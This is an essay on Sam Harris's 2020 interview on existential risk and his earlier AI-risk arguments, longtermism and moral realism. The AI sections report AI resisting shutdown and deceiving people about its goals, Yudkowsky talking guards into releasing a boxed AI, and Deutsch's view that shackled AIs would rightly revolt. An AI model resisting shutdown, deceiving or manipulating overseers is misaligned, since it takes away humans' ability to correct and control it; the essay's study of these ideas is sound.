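# Sam Harris's 2020 Future of Life Institute interview on existential risk, AI and ethics

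## Harris's case about AI before the interview, 2016 to 2018

On 1 June 2020 the Future of Life Institute published an interview of about an hour and a half in which Lucas Perry asked Sam Harris which problems matter most. Harris is an American neuroscientist, author and critic of religion who has hosted a podcast since 2013, first called *Waking Up* and later *Making Sense*. The institute is a think tank founded in 2014 that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, according to the note it appended to Davey's article *Sam Harris TED Talk* (2016). In January 2015 Elon Musk, whom Harris described as a friend, brought him to the institute's conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, where he met the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *AI: Racing Toward the Brink*, his February 2018 podcast conversation with Yudkowsky, Harris called the conference the first discussion of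 its kind that he knew of.

The interview concerned existential and global catastrophic risks. An existential risk is usually defined as a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential, but Perry used the term only for extinction. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or ruining a large part of humanity without ending it. Three more terms are useful for following Harris's argument that AI poses such dangers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any person at nearly every mental task. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and value.

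### The 2016 TED talk

Harris had already tried out much of the case in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge. He tightened it in June 2016 at TEDSummit in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk with more than six million views on TED's site. He began by complaining about people's emotional response to the danger, including his own. A forecast of famine would frighten an audience, he said, but people find death by science fiction fun.

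He then asked his listeners to picture two doors. Behind the first, people permanently stop improving intelligent machines. Intelligence is so valuable, he argued, that only something like a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid impact could make them stop, and the damage would have to hold back progress generation after generation. Such a catastrophe would be close to the worst event in history. Behind the second door, people keep improving machines until the machines are smarter than they are and begin to improve themselves, perhaps in the runaway process that the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion".

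The two doors leave out a deliberate halt. Governments could in principle forbid one line of research while other technology advanced, and that would not be a catastrophe. Harris dismissed this possibility by saying that the train has left the station and has no brake, because people want to cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease and to understand economies and the climate. He may be right, but this is a political forecast, and it is much less certain than it appears when framed as a choice between two doors.

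Harris then said that anyone who doubts that superintelligence will come must find fault with one of three assumptions. The first is that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. Brains are made of atoms and have general intelligence, so matter can have it. This assumption relies on substrate independence, the claim that a mental ability depends on how a system processes information, not on what the system is made of. The second assumption is that people will keep improving their machines, and the third is that humans are not at or near the peak of intelligence. Harris placed a chicken, an ordinary person and the mathematician John von Neumann on a scale of intelligence and said that the scale very probably extends far past von Neumann.

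Harris added that the rate of progress does not matter, because any progress gets there eventually. This does not quite follow, because gains can continue forever without reaching a given point. For example, a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never adds up to more than one. Human brains show that physics allows intelligence up to the human level, so only the limits of engineers could keep AI below it. A ceiling just above that level is harder to rule out. Harris relied here on the third assumption, which he defended mainly by an argument from speed.

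Harris described a hypothetical machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Because electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he said, the machine should think about a million times faster than the team. In one week it would do a million weeks of work, or roughly 19,000 years, which Harris rounded to 20,000.

Harris's multiplication is correct, but its premise is doubtful because circuit speed is not the same as thinking speed. A program may need a great many electronic steps to do what a brain does in one, and it also needs hardware to run on. At the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, Ruchir Puri of IBM said that one graphics processor draws about 250 watts and that a narrow task took thousands of them, while a brain runs on 20 watts. Research also depends on processes that move at their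 own pace, such as cell growth and clinical trials. If one per cent of a project must proceed at ordinary speed, a machine that does the other 99 per cent instantly finishes the whole only a hundred times sooner, so a week of running yields about two years of work. That is ten thousand times less than Harris's figure but still alarming, and the speedup could be much greater in mathematics or programming, where little depends on experiment.

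The reassurance Harris heard most often was that advanced AI was 50 or 100 years away. One researcher had compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Harris called the argument about time a non sequitur, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build such a machine safely. He borrowed an analogy from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, that people would feel some urgency if an alien civilisation announced it would arrive in 50 years. The analogy is a good argument against complacency, but it is less useful as a guide to action because it assumes a fixed date. Researchers in 2016 had no such date, and they had nothing resembling the system they would have to make safe.

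Two of the worries in the talk apply even if the machine is perfectly obedient. The first is that a superintelligence would be the perfect labour-saving device, able to design machines that do any physical work for little more than the cost of raw materials. Harris thought that under present political arrangements, a few trillionaires might prosper while everyone else was left to starve. The second is that rival governments might panic. If Russia or China heard that a Silicon Valley company was about to deploy such a system, a six-month lead would look like 500,000 years, so even a rumour could set off a conflict. Harris's figure multiplies half a year by the million-fold speed in his earlier example, and is no more reliable than that example. The political point would hold with a much smaller lead, because governments act on what they fear a rival can do.

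Harris admitted that he had no solution. He wanted something like the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, to work out how to avoid an arms race and how to build AI in line with human interests. He said people may get only one chance to set the initial conditions for a machine that can alter itself.

### Why a superintelligence would be dangerous

The three assumptions support the eventual arrival of superintelligence, but they don't cover its goals. Without a further premise about those goals, it might be harmless. Harris addressed this gap in the TED talk with an analogy to ants. People do not hate ants and often step around them, yet they wipe out a colony without a qualm when they put up a building. Machines far more competent than people might treat people the same way if their goals diverged even slightly from ours. The analogy is a vivid illustration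 of power combined with indifference, but ants did not build people or influence what people care about.

Harris returned to the subject with two specialists. Russell came on the podcast in November 2016, and they discussed E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live underground and depend for everything on a machine that eventually fails. The machine serves people well but makes them helpless, a danger Harris had passed over in the talk with a joke about Frisbee and massages. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, followed in August 2017. He had already touched on AI risk with Harris in *A Conversation with Max Tegmark* (2015), and he brought more hope to the topic. According to one listener's *Notes* on the 2017 episode, he and Harris discussed what superintelligence could do for medicine, safety and justice, and treated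 containing it as both a moral and a technical problem. Tegmark also sorted life into stages. Evolution fixes both the hardware and the software of a bacterium, but humans can learn new software.

In 2018, Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the missing premise at length. He and Harris first agreed that intelligence is roughly the ability to achieve goals flexibly and in many environments. By that definition, a system can be highly intelligent whatever its goals are. Yudkowsky then defended the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

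He imagines a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would become very good at making paperclips. They would still grow food, research better methods and defend themselves against attack, because all of that would help them make more paperclips. He then replaces the paid humans with a machine that values paperclips for their own sake. The machine has a different utility function, meaning a rule that ranks outcomes by how strongly an agent works to bring them about, but it can use every strategy the humans used. It only has to keep working out which policy leads to the most paperclips and carry that policy out.

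Yudkowsky, who as far as he knows invented the paperclip example, objected to the popular version, in which a factory owner gives a foolish order. He argued that nobody at Google would tell an AI to fill the universe with paperclips. He worried instead that builders would try to give an AI a sensible goal, fail, and end up with a system whose goal is worthless by anyone's standards.

Yudkowsky used an analogy with evolution to argue that such a machine was likely as well as possible. Natural selection "trained" humans only to spread their genes, but it produced creatures with hundreds of other goals and not that one. He expected the same of gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small corrections. A system trained to do a task need not end up with that task as its goal. He also argued that some intermediate steps are useful whatever the system's goal is,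 which he called instrumental convergence. He cited Russell's remark that a robot cannot bring the coffee if it is dead, so even a coffee-fetching machine has a reason to resist being switched off. It may also have a reason to deceive people about its goals.

Harris also argued, more simply, that an unsafe superintelligence must be easier to build than a safe one because more of the possible superintelligences are unsafe. This argument is weak, because engineers do not pick designs at random. The evolution analogy is better, though it rests on a single case, and nobody examined the products of natural selection and corrected them toward a goal. Yudkowsky answered that the people who build neural networks mostly observe surface behaviour and do not understand what happens inside. He did not think alignment was impossible, but he feared that an aligned system might take two years longer to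 build than a careless one, and that nobody in a race would wait.

Harris accepted most of this. He thinks intelligence and good values do converge in places, including on human wellbeing, and the two men disagreed about how facts bear on values. But he granted the only point the argument required, that a mind could be brilliant and care about nothing people would recognise as good.

Yudkowsky also gave Harris a way to argue that AI could be dangerous without defending the intelligence explosion from his TED talk. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had taught itself chess and Go and matched or overtaken the best specialised programs within about a day, without redesigning itself in any deep way. Yudkowsky therefore thought that AI might become dangerous with much less self-improvement than he had once supposed.

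Harris and Yudkowsky also agreed that "human-level" AI is a mirage if the phrase means a machine equal to people at everything and better at nothing. Harris had called it a false goal in 2015. A phone's calculator is already superhuman at arithmetic, and any general system with access to one would be too, from its first day. He is right that abilities will be mixed, but it does not follow that machines will jump from below people to above them, since a system can calculate faultlessly and remain poor at other things for years. There may therefore be no clear point at which people would know to start worrying. Yudkowsky compared the situation to experiments in which smoke seeps into a room with three people in it. Someone reacts only about a third of the time, because each person looks to the others, who are trying to seem calm.

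### The doubts of Deutsch and Tyson

Harris raised the objections of two earlier guests with Yudkowsky. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of the theory of quantum computation, regards future AIs as humanity's descendants, who will inherit human values and improve on them. Yudkowsky replied that this doesn't help if it is true by definition. People can define an advanced AI as a nice one, he argued, but a machine that turns out not to be nice will still exist. Harris objected that this was unfair to Deutsch, who held only that people would have to be very stupid to build something that destroyed them.

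In Harris and Deutsch's *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), Deutsch started from the universality of computation. He argued that any general-purpose computer can perform any transformation of information, given enough memory and time, and that a brain can too. An AI could therefore differ from people only in its knowledge, memory and speed, and people could add memory and speed with implants. He said that AIs would be people, raised in human culture, and that fear of them resembles the old fear of wayward teenagers. He warned that they would revolt if shackled, "quite rightly so". He also rejected the idea of a mind ruled by one fixed goal, since humans are born afraid of heights but some learn to enjoy parachuting. He saw morality as a kind of knowledge that grows by correcting errors.

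Harris answered with the speed example, in which teenagers who think a million times faster than their parents would do 20,000 years of scheming every week. Deutsch replied that they would have to do one year of it first, and at that point people could still argue with them or learn from them, using brain add-ons if necessary. Harris doubted that the add-ons would be ready, because joining a brain to a superintelligence may well be harder than building the superintelligence, and competitors in a race do the easier thing first, as he said in the TED talk. Harris has the stronger argument here, because Deutsch's reply depends on the add-ons arriving before superintelligence, and he gave little reason to expect that order.

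When pressed on whether someone could build a paperclip maximiser, Deutsch conceded that no fundamental principle prevents it. He said that culture has imperfect ways of stopping such projects. This is a judgement about how sensibly people will behave, and Harris saw at once that it was a much weaker claim than the one about computation.

The remaining disagreement is over whether an artificial mind would revise its goals as people do. Deutsch's examples, the parachutist and the person who chooses celibacy, are all human. Yudkowsky accepted that people's values change as they grow smarter but denied that every possible mind works that way. The parachutist example doesn't show whether a machine with a different history would revise its goals. Deutsch kept his position, and the introduction to his 2019 essay in the collection *Possible Minds* presents him as pleading for AGI to be free to form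 its own conjectures.

Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist who directs the Hayden Planetarium in New York, had told Harris that if an AI made too many paperclips he would unplug it or shoot it. Yudkowsky suggested that Tyson imagine himself inside the box, cleverer than the man with the gun. Tyson would then look for a way to win the man over rather than threaten him, and people are open to influence in ways they cannot list in advance. To make the point, Yudkowsky had twice played a confined AI in an online chat, and both times the person guarding it agreed to let him out. Since he kept the conversations secret, nobody can tell how far the result would apply to a trained guard. The argument does not depend on those chats, because a plan to switch the machine off works only if people notice in time that they should.

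Tyson raised a different doubt when he chaired the American Museum of Natural History debate in 2018. He asked why anyone should assume that a clever enough computer will be conscious when nobody understands consciousness. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought the question was irrelevant, since people would have to deal with such a machine whether it was conscious or not. Tegmark agreed, and later said that a heat-seeking missile has no emotions, but nobody would want one behind them.

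Tyson has since changed sides. According to TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal*, he now calls superintelligence "lethal" and wants every country to agree by treaty not to build it. Harris had not allowed for such a deliberate halt in 2016.

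## June 2020: which problems Harris put first, and his doubts about longtermism

When Perry interviewed Harris, COVID-19 had kept much of the world at home for several months. Perry first asked which problems matter most. He was ready to discuss nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and Harris's answer surprised him. Harris said the fundamental problem is communication, because people cannot talk one another into a shared view of the facts (Future of Life Institute, *Sam Harris on Global Priorities, Existential Risk, and What Matters Most*, 2020). He described this as a problem of value alignment between human beings, and he thought that failing to solve it blocks everything else that requires cooperation.

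### Getting people to agree

The pandemic was his main evidence. New Yorkers could watch the illness spread through Italy a few weeks before it reached them, yet some very smart people decided it was a kind of hoax. Harris acknowledged real uncertainty about the virus, but not enough to explain why people disagreed so much about what was happening. After that, he thought it was far-fetched to expect people to think clearly about climate change.

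He blamed incentives for much of this. Media companies that depend on advertising earn more from sensational stories than from accurate ones, and Facebook let political advertisers aim distorted messages at small groups of voters. Politics and religion also give people an identity to defend. He wanted a different business model for digital media and an education that trains people to follow an argument without caring which conclusion it reaches. He said that people who reject an idea because it offends a cherished belief should take their dislike as a warning about themselves, not as evidence against the idea. Beyond that he had little new to suggest, since he thought honest conversation was the only way people can reach agreement.

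Yet he also proposed two ways to act without agreement. On climate change, he wanted a technological elite to make carbon-neutral cars and other products that people would buy anyway, so that nobody had to persuade half of America to sacrifice. He went further on pandemics, saying that if the public would not take the danger seriously, competent people had to get into power, prepare "behind closed doors" and "just ram it through". He asked for the urgency of a Manhattan Project, as he had for AI in 2016.

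This is hard to reconcile with his faith in conversation. The climate proposal is the milder of the two, because nobody has to buy the car. The pandemic proposal depends on officials who owe their power to voters, so someone has to persuade the public at least once. A government can stockpile masks or pay for vaccine research without much public argument, but it cannot easily vaccinate people who think the disease is a hoax. Making decisions in private also gives suspicious people another reason to distrust it. Harris may have meant expert action as a stopgap while public reasoning slowly improves, but he didn't explain how to keep it from making that improvement harder.

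### Why he feared a ruined world more than extinction

Harris agreed with Perry that far too few people think about human extinction. But he worried more about a catastrophe that leaves survivors in misery, because he thought it much more likely. He imagined life in every city in the world becoming like a mediocre day in the Syrian civil war.

His example was a virus that spreads as easily as measles and kills 70 per cent of the people it infects. If all 7.8 billion or so people then alive caught it, about 5.5 billion would die and 2.3 billion would survive, roughly the world's population in 1940. Harris guessed that fewer would survive, from millions to hundreds of millions. For only 100 million to remain, hunger and disorder would have to kill about 96 per cent of those who survived the virus. Even then the species would be far from extinct. Harris said much the same of nuclear war, since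 killing everyone would take a bigger war and a worse nuclear winter than killing most people.

Harris said nuclear war might never happen, though he thought old technology and bizarre launch procedures could set one off by accident. A pandemic, he said, was certain to come sooner or later, and governments were still unprepared. He called COVID-19 a dress rehearsal, about as benign as a pandemic could be while still causing serious trouble.

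Whether Harris was describing an existential risk depends on the definition. By Perry's narrow definition, the ruined world was only a global catastrophic risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the usual, wider definition in 2002. A similar one accompanies *Existential Risk* (2020), Harris's podcast conversation with the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and covers both extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation.

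Harris spoke of "unrecoverable misery", which would qualify under either of the wider definitions. But he also said it would last "for a good long while", which sounds temporary. When Perry asked whether such conditions could be permanent, Harris explained how hard it is to kill everyone. Perry then suggested that the misery might last a few hundred years or less, and Harris did not object. So they never settled whether the survivors could rebuild, which matters more than which label applies.

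Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher whose work Harris praised in the interview, explained why in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the greatest difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors' descendants might have a billion years of history ahead of them.

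### The argument from future lives

Perry put a version of this thought to Harris as longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. The argument relies on expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that a safety programme lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The expected gain is 10 trillion times 0.001, or 10 billion lives, which is more than the number of people alive in 2020. A sceptic who expects only a tenth as many future people would still calculate an expected gain of a billion lives.

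The calculation gives possible people the same weight as living ones and assumes that their lives will be good. It also requires someone to know that the programme lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points rather than not at all. But much of the practical case holds even if one ignores future people. Extinction would kill everyone alive, so the same programme would save 7.8 million living people in expectation. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe at one in six, an estimate featured in *Making Sense of Existential Threat and Nuclear War*, an audio documentary drawn from Harris's podcast. If Ord is even roughly right, the danger to living people is enough to justify working on the problem.

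Harris first replied that the argument does not move people. He said that they neglect even their own futures because of hyperbolic discounting. In the standard formula, a reward A after a delay D feels worth A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which feels like only $55. If both rewards are delayed by 30 days, the order reverses, and $110 on day 31 narrowly beats $100 on day 30. Smokers do something similar when they plan to quit next month but light a cigarette tonight. Harris, who has children, said that he spends essentially no time thinking about the lives of his future grandchildren. He joked that caring about people much further off takes a "science fiction geek gene", or a plan to live long enough to board the starship.

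This is a point about psychology, and a longtermist can accept all of it. Harris himself called the fading of concern irrational, and later in the interview he said that distance in time and space has no moral significance. His point was more about how to persuade people. He said many are stumped when asked what would be wrong with everyone dying painlessly tonight, since nobody would be left to grieve. They find it easier to care if they picture their grandchildren living unendurable lives.

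Perry asked whether appeals of this kind were the main way to reach the public. Harris thought they were half of the message, and the other half was how good life could become. He cited the psychologist Steven Pinker on past progress and David Deutsch's view that knowledge can solve any problem that the laws of physics allow. The same knowledge also brings the danger. A century ago no small group could have ruined life for everyone, but Harris thought five people might now be able to make and release an engineered virus.

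### Harris's doubts about the value of future lives

Harris also doubted the calculation is correct. He asked Perry to imagine that everyone alive freely decides not to have children, perhaps because they think the Earth is overpopulated, without ever having heard of existential risk. No identifiable person would lose anything, yet on the longtermist calculation these people would be the worst who had ever lived. Harris thought this judgment failed to capture either their experience or their intentions.

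People can do enormous harm without being to blame for it, so a longtermist can excuse the last generation and still regret the outcome. Perry answered along these lines. Using Harris's moral landscape, a picture of better and worse states of conscious life, he said that a mountain is still there even if nobody sees it. On a purely consequentialist view, which judges acts only by their results, he was comfortable saying that humanity ending because people had no children would probably be one of the worst things ever to happen.

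Harris conceded that the best things that might have happened would be lost, but he denied that this was as bad as "creating some hell and populating it". He believed that suffering and happiness are not symmetrical. He said most people would decline an hour of the greatest possible happiness if an hour of the worst possible suffering had to follow it, and he shared their intuition. Perry was suspicious of this intuition but didn't pursue it.

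The intuition is plausible, though it may depend partly on the order of the two hours, since the agony comes last. It also supports a weaker conclusion than Harris seemed to want. Even if an hour of the worst misery counts ten times as much as an hour of the greatest happiness, a future with a hundred such happy hours for every miserable one would still be well worth having. Only someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering could dismiss the value of the future on these grounds. Harris doesn't think this, since he told Perry that a universe still full of bright and creative minds in a billion years would be much better than any alternative.

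His stronger objection concerns people who will never exist. If an outcome is bad only when it is bad for somebody, a painless end to the species harms nobody by preventing later births. But Harris did not fully accept that principle, because he called the lost future a negative outcome. He believed the missing lives count for something but did not say how much. Simply adding up the well-being in every life leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members are very happy. Harris discussed that problem with the philosopher Michael Plant in *How to Do the Most Good* (2025).

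Harris had been worrying about the asymmetry for some time. He discussed it with Bostrom in *Will We Destroy the Future?* (Harris, 2019). They also talked about Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that continued invention may eventually produce a technology that destroys civilisation unless governments become much better at preventing its use. One possible answer they discussed was "turnkey totalitarianism", which goes well beyond the closed doors of the 2020 interview. Harris's conversation with Ord came out on 23 June 2020, three weeks after the one with Perry. They discussed the asymmetry again, along with population ethics and the difference between bad things and the absence of good ones.

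Perry thought meditation might make longtermism easier to feel. His own sense of being a separate self had weakened, partly through Harris's work, and it bothered him less that the minds of a billion years from now would not be his. Harris connected this with Parfit's puzzles about whether the person who wakes up is the same one who went to sleep, but said such arguments rarely change anyone's experience, whereas meditation can reveal consciousness with no self at its centre. Losing the sense of self might remove one source of selfishness, but it does not establish that future lives have value, and a person who cares less about the self might care less about the future too. Perry conceded that the idea would probably not help most people.

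### Giving, meat and wild animals

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping that do the most good. Harris credited it with separating the good that a gift does from the pleasure of giving. He said that news channels will spend days on one girl who has fallen down a well and five minutes on a famine, and he admitted to the same bias. In 2016 the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, persuaded him on Harris's podcast that the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, was among the best uses of a dollar. Harris didn't find bed nets exciting, so he automated his donations so that they didn't depend on his enthusiasm. He thought that Bill Gates might do more good than an army of saints, whatever Gates was like in private.

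MacAskill returned in 2020. According to the EA Forum entry on Harris, their conversations prompted Harris and many listeners to join Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In StationLM's *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (2026), a transcript of a later episode, MacAskill said that 1,200 pledges had come from people who follow the podcast and that over $30 million had been donated. He estimated that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. If all the money went to charities that effective, it would save about 6,000 lives.

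For farmed animals, Harris again looked for a solution that didn't depend on persuasion. He had invested in Memphis Meats, which grows meat from animal cells, and he expected a good enough substitute to close slaughterhouses sooner than ethical argument could. He also said that raising healthy vegan children is difficult. That may be true, but people can reject factory farming without becoming vegan. New products can also meet political opposition, as cultivated meat did when Florida banned its sale in 2024. Meanwhile, campaigners have made progress by persuading companies instead of the whole public. MacAskill told Harris in 2026 that retailers and restaurant chains had kept 92 per cent of their pledges to stop using eggs from caged hens, after campaigns that cost only tens of millions of dollars.

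Perry also raised the suffering of wild animals. Harris called the wish to protect rabbits from foxes a *reductio ad absurdum*, a conclusion so absurd that the reasoning behind it must be wrong. He said anyone who took it seriously should prefer that wild animals did not exist, or even welcome an asteroid. But when Perry replied that a safer and more advanced civilisation would have to face the question, Harris granted that nature may be "just a horror show", and that people might one day, with the help of an aligned AGI, make a compassionate decision to switch it off.

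A *reductio* works only if the conclusion is absurd, and Harris had just accepted that this one might be true. His remaining objection was practical, since nobody currently knows how to help wild animals without causing other harm. He was also unsure of the facts, and wondered whether cicadas already enjoy a bliss people know nothing about.

Harris put the objection differently in 2026. Rabbits and foxes came up again, along with shrimp and digital minds. He said he was not prejudging whether such beings suffer, but he feared that ordinary people would hear these arguments, decide that philosophers had gone crazy and go back to caring only about their families. MacAskill doubted the case for shrimp, but he defended the people who explore such questions and said that the early Quakers who opposed slavery had also looked like cranks. Harris's worry is reasonable for a charity choosing its advertisements,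 but it has no bearing on whether shrimp can suffer. In 2020 he had told Perry that a face or a familiar voice has no moral significance, and he thought it entirely valid to worry about suffering machines.

### After Sam Bankman-Fried

In *How Much Does the Future Matter?* (August 2022), Harris talked to MacAskill about longtermism and the problems with expected-value reasoning. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later received a 25-year sentence for fraud. Bankman-Fried was the best-known example of "earning to give", taking a high-paying job to donate the earnings, and Harris had interviewed him about it in December 2021. Within days of the collapse, Harris released *The Fall of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022), an episode on the affair and the future of effective altruism. A year later, in *Animal Minds & Moral Truths* (2023), he and the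 philosopher Peter Singer discussed their concerns about the movement and the problems with focusing on existential risk.

Harris did not give up the principles of effective altruism. He and MacAskill discussed the Bankman-Fried fraud at length in April 2024, and a listener's recap appears in a forum thread, AnonymousTurtle's *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF & EA* (2024). Harris said that rejecting effective altruism because of Bankman-Fried was like rejecting vegetarianism because of Hitler's diet. He suggested that either Bankman-Fried had used the movement as cover from the start, or his ideas about ethics and risk had led him into a series of bets that was bound to fail eventually. MacAskill rejected both explanations and blamed hubris.

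Harris's second explanation bears on the argument for longtermism. He thought people should have seen a warning in Bankman-Fried's statement to the economist Tyler Cowen that he would keep accepting a favourable double-or-nothing bet. If each round gives a 51 per cent chance of doubling everything and a 49 per cent chance of losing it all, ten rounds raise the expected total by about 22 per cent, but the chance of having anything left is about one in 840. Anyone who always maximises expected value should keep playing. The boldest longtermist arguments, which weigh a tiny probability against an enormous future, need the same kind of reasoning.

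MacAskill denied that longtermism was to blame, because people can also justify extreme behaviour by pointing to present suffering. He thought the best criticism of longtermism was that AI might threaten people alive now, so making the case no longer required appealing to the far future. Several people in the AnonymousTurtle thread found the conversation too gentle. Stuart Buck wanted the questions to be more aggressive, at "some level above zero".

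By March 2026 Harris still valued his pledge, which he described as 10 per cent of his pre-tax earnings. He repeated that the worst pains are worse than the best pleasures are good, but he gave more weight than in 2020 to the loss when people fail to achieve happiness. His main complaint was that effective altruists favour what they can measure and may miss the problems that block everything else. For example, Joe Rogan and other podcasters had interviewed Donald Trump for hours without, in his view, asking one sceptical question. Harris said that preventing this might have mattered more than anything on the website of GiveWell, the charity evaluator.

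Harris here presents the communication problem again, this time as a cause for donors. He is right that a cause can be important even if it is hard to measure. His example is weaker, because he said these interviews were among many things that had perhaps "overdetermined" Trump's victory, and removing one cause of an overdetermined event does not prevent it. He acknowledged that the project was not the most realistic target for philanthropy.

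## Moral facts and wellbeing in the interview

Towards the end of the interview, Perry turned to the moral theory behind Harris's priorities, which Harris had set out in *The Moral Landscape* (2010). Harris argued that moral truths exist without God and that science can discover them. He rejected both the view of many religious people that moral truth comes from God and the view of many secular people that morality is only a product of evolution and culture. He pictured all the possible states of conscious beings as a landscape in which height represents wellbeing, so the peaks are the best lives possible and the valleys are the deepest suffering. He allowed for many peaks, since people may be able to flourish in very different ways.

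Perry thought this amounted to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whether or not anyone believes them, and Harris agreed. He explained realism as the idea that "it's possible not to know what you're missing". He started with consciousness, saying that everyone might be wrong to believe that sea cucumbers feel nothing, because a sea cucumber either has experiences or it doesn't. The same goes for suffering, including one's own. A person can choose one way of living and never learn that another would have made them much happier.

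Few people would deny that there are facts about who suffers and how much, or that people get these facts wrong. But a moral realist also has to show that less suffering is better, and Harris had a separate argument for that.

### The worst possible misery for everyone

The argument goes like this:

1. Conscious beings can have experiences that range from the horrific to the sublime.
2. At the bottom of the range is "the worst possible misery for everyone", in which every conscious being suffers as much as it can and nothing good comes of it. If the word "bad" means anything, it applies to this.
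3. Moving away from that condition is better than staying in it.
4. Which actions lead away from it depends on how minds and the rest of the world work, so that is a question of fact.
5. Morality is therefore a navigation problem, and "should" is shorthand for pointing out the better direction.

Harris told Perry that people who ask who is to say that the worst possible misery is bad are making "unintelligible noises". In *The Facts Fetish*, his 2010 review of the book, the philosopher Thomas Nagel agreed that a world of universal misery is plainly worse than a happy one. Nagel thought this as obvious as the fact that elephants are larger than mice, but he added that it is not true by definition. Harris sometimes talks as if it were. If he is making a claim about the world, and not just explaining how people use the word "bad", he has started from a value judgment, and his critics want to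 know where it came from.

### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Yudkowsky gave an example in the 2018 conversation. The fact that it is cloudy doesn't imply that I shouldn't go for a walk, unless I already accept that one shouldn't walk when it is cloudy. On the usual reading of Hume, a conclusion about what ought to be can't follow from facts alone and needs at least one premise about what ought to be.

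Harris called Hume's paragraph flippant and misleading. He told Perry that anyone troubled by the word "ought" can drop it, because the range of possible experience exists regardless and people clearly prefer one end of it. He had argued this more fully in *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape* (Harris, 2011), where he said that scientists also begin with values, such as respect for evidence and logic, that they cannot prove to someone who rejects them. Doctors likewise assume that health is worth having. He thought that avoiding the worst possible misery was just as basic.

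The book also offered evidence from brain scans, in which Harris and his colleagues had found some of the same regions active when people judge factual and ethical statements. In The New York Review of Books in 2011, the biologist H. Allen Orr asked whether Harris would also call the difference between addition and multiplication an illusion if both used the same regions. Orr is right that the scans are beside the point, since they cannot show whether a fact can justify a value. He agreed that wellbeing is a sensible aim for ethics but said no experiment had established it. People can learn from medicine how to live longer, but not whether a long life is the ultimate value. Brian Earp later made a similar argument in *Science Cannot Determine Human Values* (2016), writing that science can inform moral reasoning but that the moral premises come from elsewhere.

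### Ryan Born's essay and Harris's reply

In August 2013 Harris invited anyone to refute the central argument of *The Moral Landscape* in under 1,000 words, offering $2,000 for the best essay and $20,000 for one that changed his mind. More than 400 people entered. The philosopher Russell Blackford, who had already criticised the book, chose an essay by Ryan Born, who had taught philosophy at Georgia State University. The winning essay appeared in *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (Harris, 2014).

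Born attacked the comparison with science and medicine. He argued that logic and evidence guide physicists without dictating which theory will win. But if Harris assumes that wellbeing is the only thing good in itself, and that people ought to maximise it, he has settled the main dispute in moral philosophy before the research starts. Born also thought medicine was a poor comparison. Nobody can make sense of medicine without assuming that health is good, but people can make sense of morality without assuming that wellbeing is the highest good, because there are serious rival theories, such as virtue ethics, which gives first place to good character. A real science of morality would have to work out which theory is correct, and Born thought this was a job for philosophers.

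Harris defended his view a week later in *Clarifying the Moral Landscape* (2014). He said that Born was asking for a kind of justification that no science can give, since physicists cannot use physics to justify logic. He also thought the rival theories implicitly depend on wellbeing. Kant's categorical imperative tests whether one could will everyone to act on the same principle, and Harris argued that nobody would defend it if it reliably made everyone miserable. In his view, even bad intentions are bad because of what they lead to. His example was a man who kicks a puppy for fun and happens to knock it out of the path of a car. The puppy survives, but Harris thought such a man would go on making life worse for himself and everyone around him.

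Harris is right that no inquiry can prove its own starting points. But Born objected to how much Harris's starting point settles, and Harris's reply to that was weak. He said that the landscape has countless peaks, so he hadn't fixed the findings in advance, but he had still fixed what counts as a peak, which is what the rival theories disagree about. His remark about Kant shows only that wellbeing matters, when he needs to show that nothing else does. The philosopher Mark Warren, in *The Worst Possible Misery for Anyone*, compares Harris to a mechanic who sees that a completely rusted car won't run, concludes that a car's condition is entirely a matter of rust, and sprays the engine with Rust-Oleum when a customer comes in about the radio.

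Harris also tries to translate "should" into plain description, claiming that "You shouldn't lie" means the same as "Lying needlessly complicates people's lives, destroys reputations, and undermines trust." The two are not quite equivalent, because a con man can agree with the second sentence and feel no pull to stop, and "needlessly" is already a judgment. Harris accepts the point about the con man, because he thinks there is no more an imperative to be good than there is to be smart or sane. His position is consistent, but it leaves out the sense of obligation that many people regard as central to morality. It also replaces the value judgment in "should" with one in "better", so he has not derived a value from facts alone.

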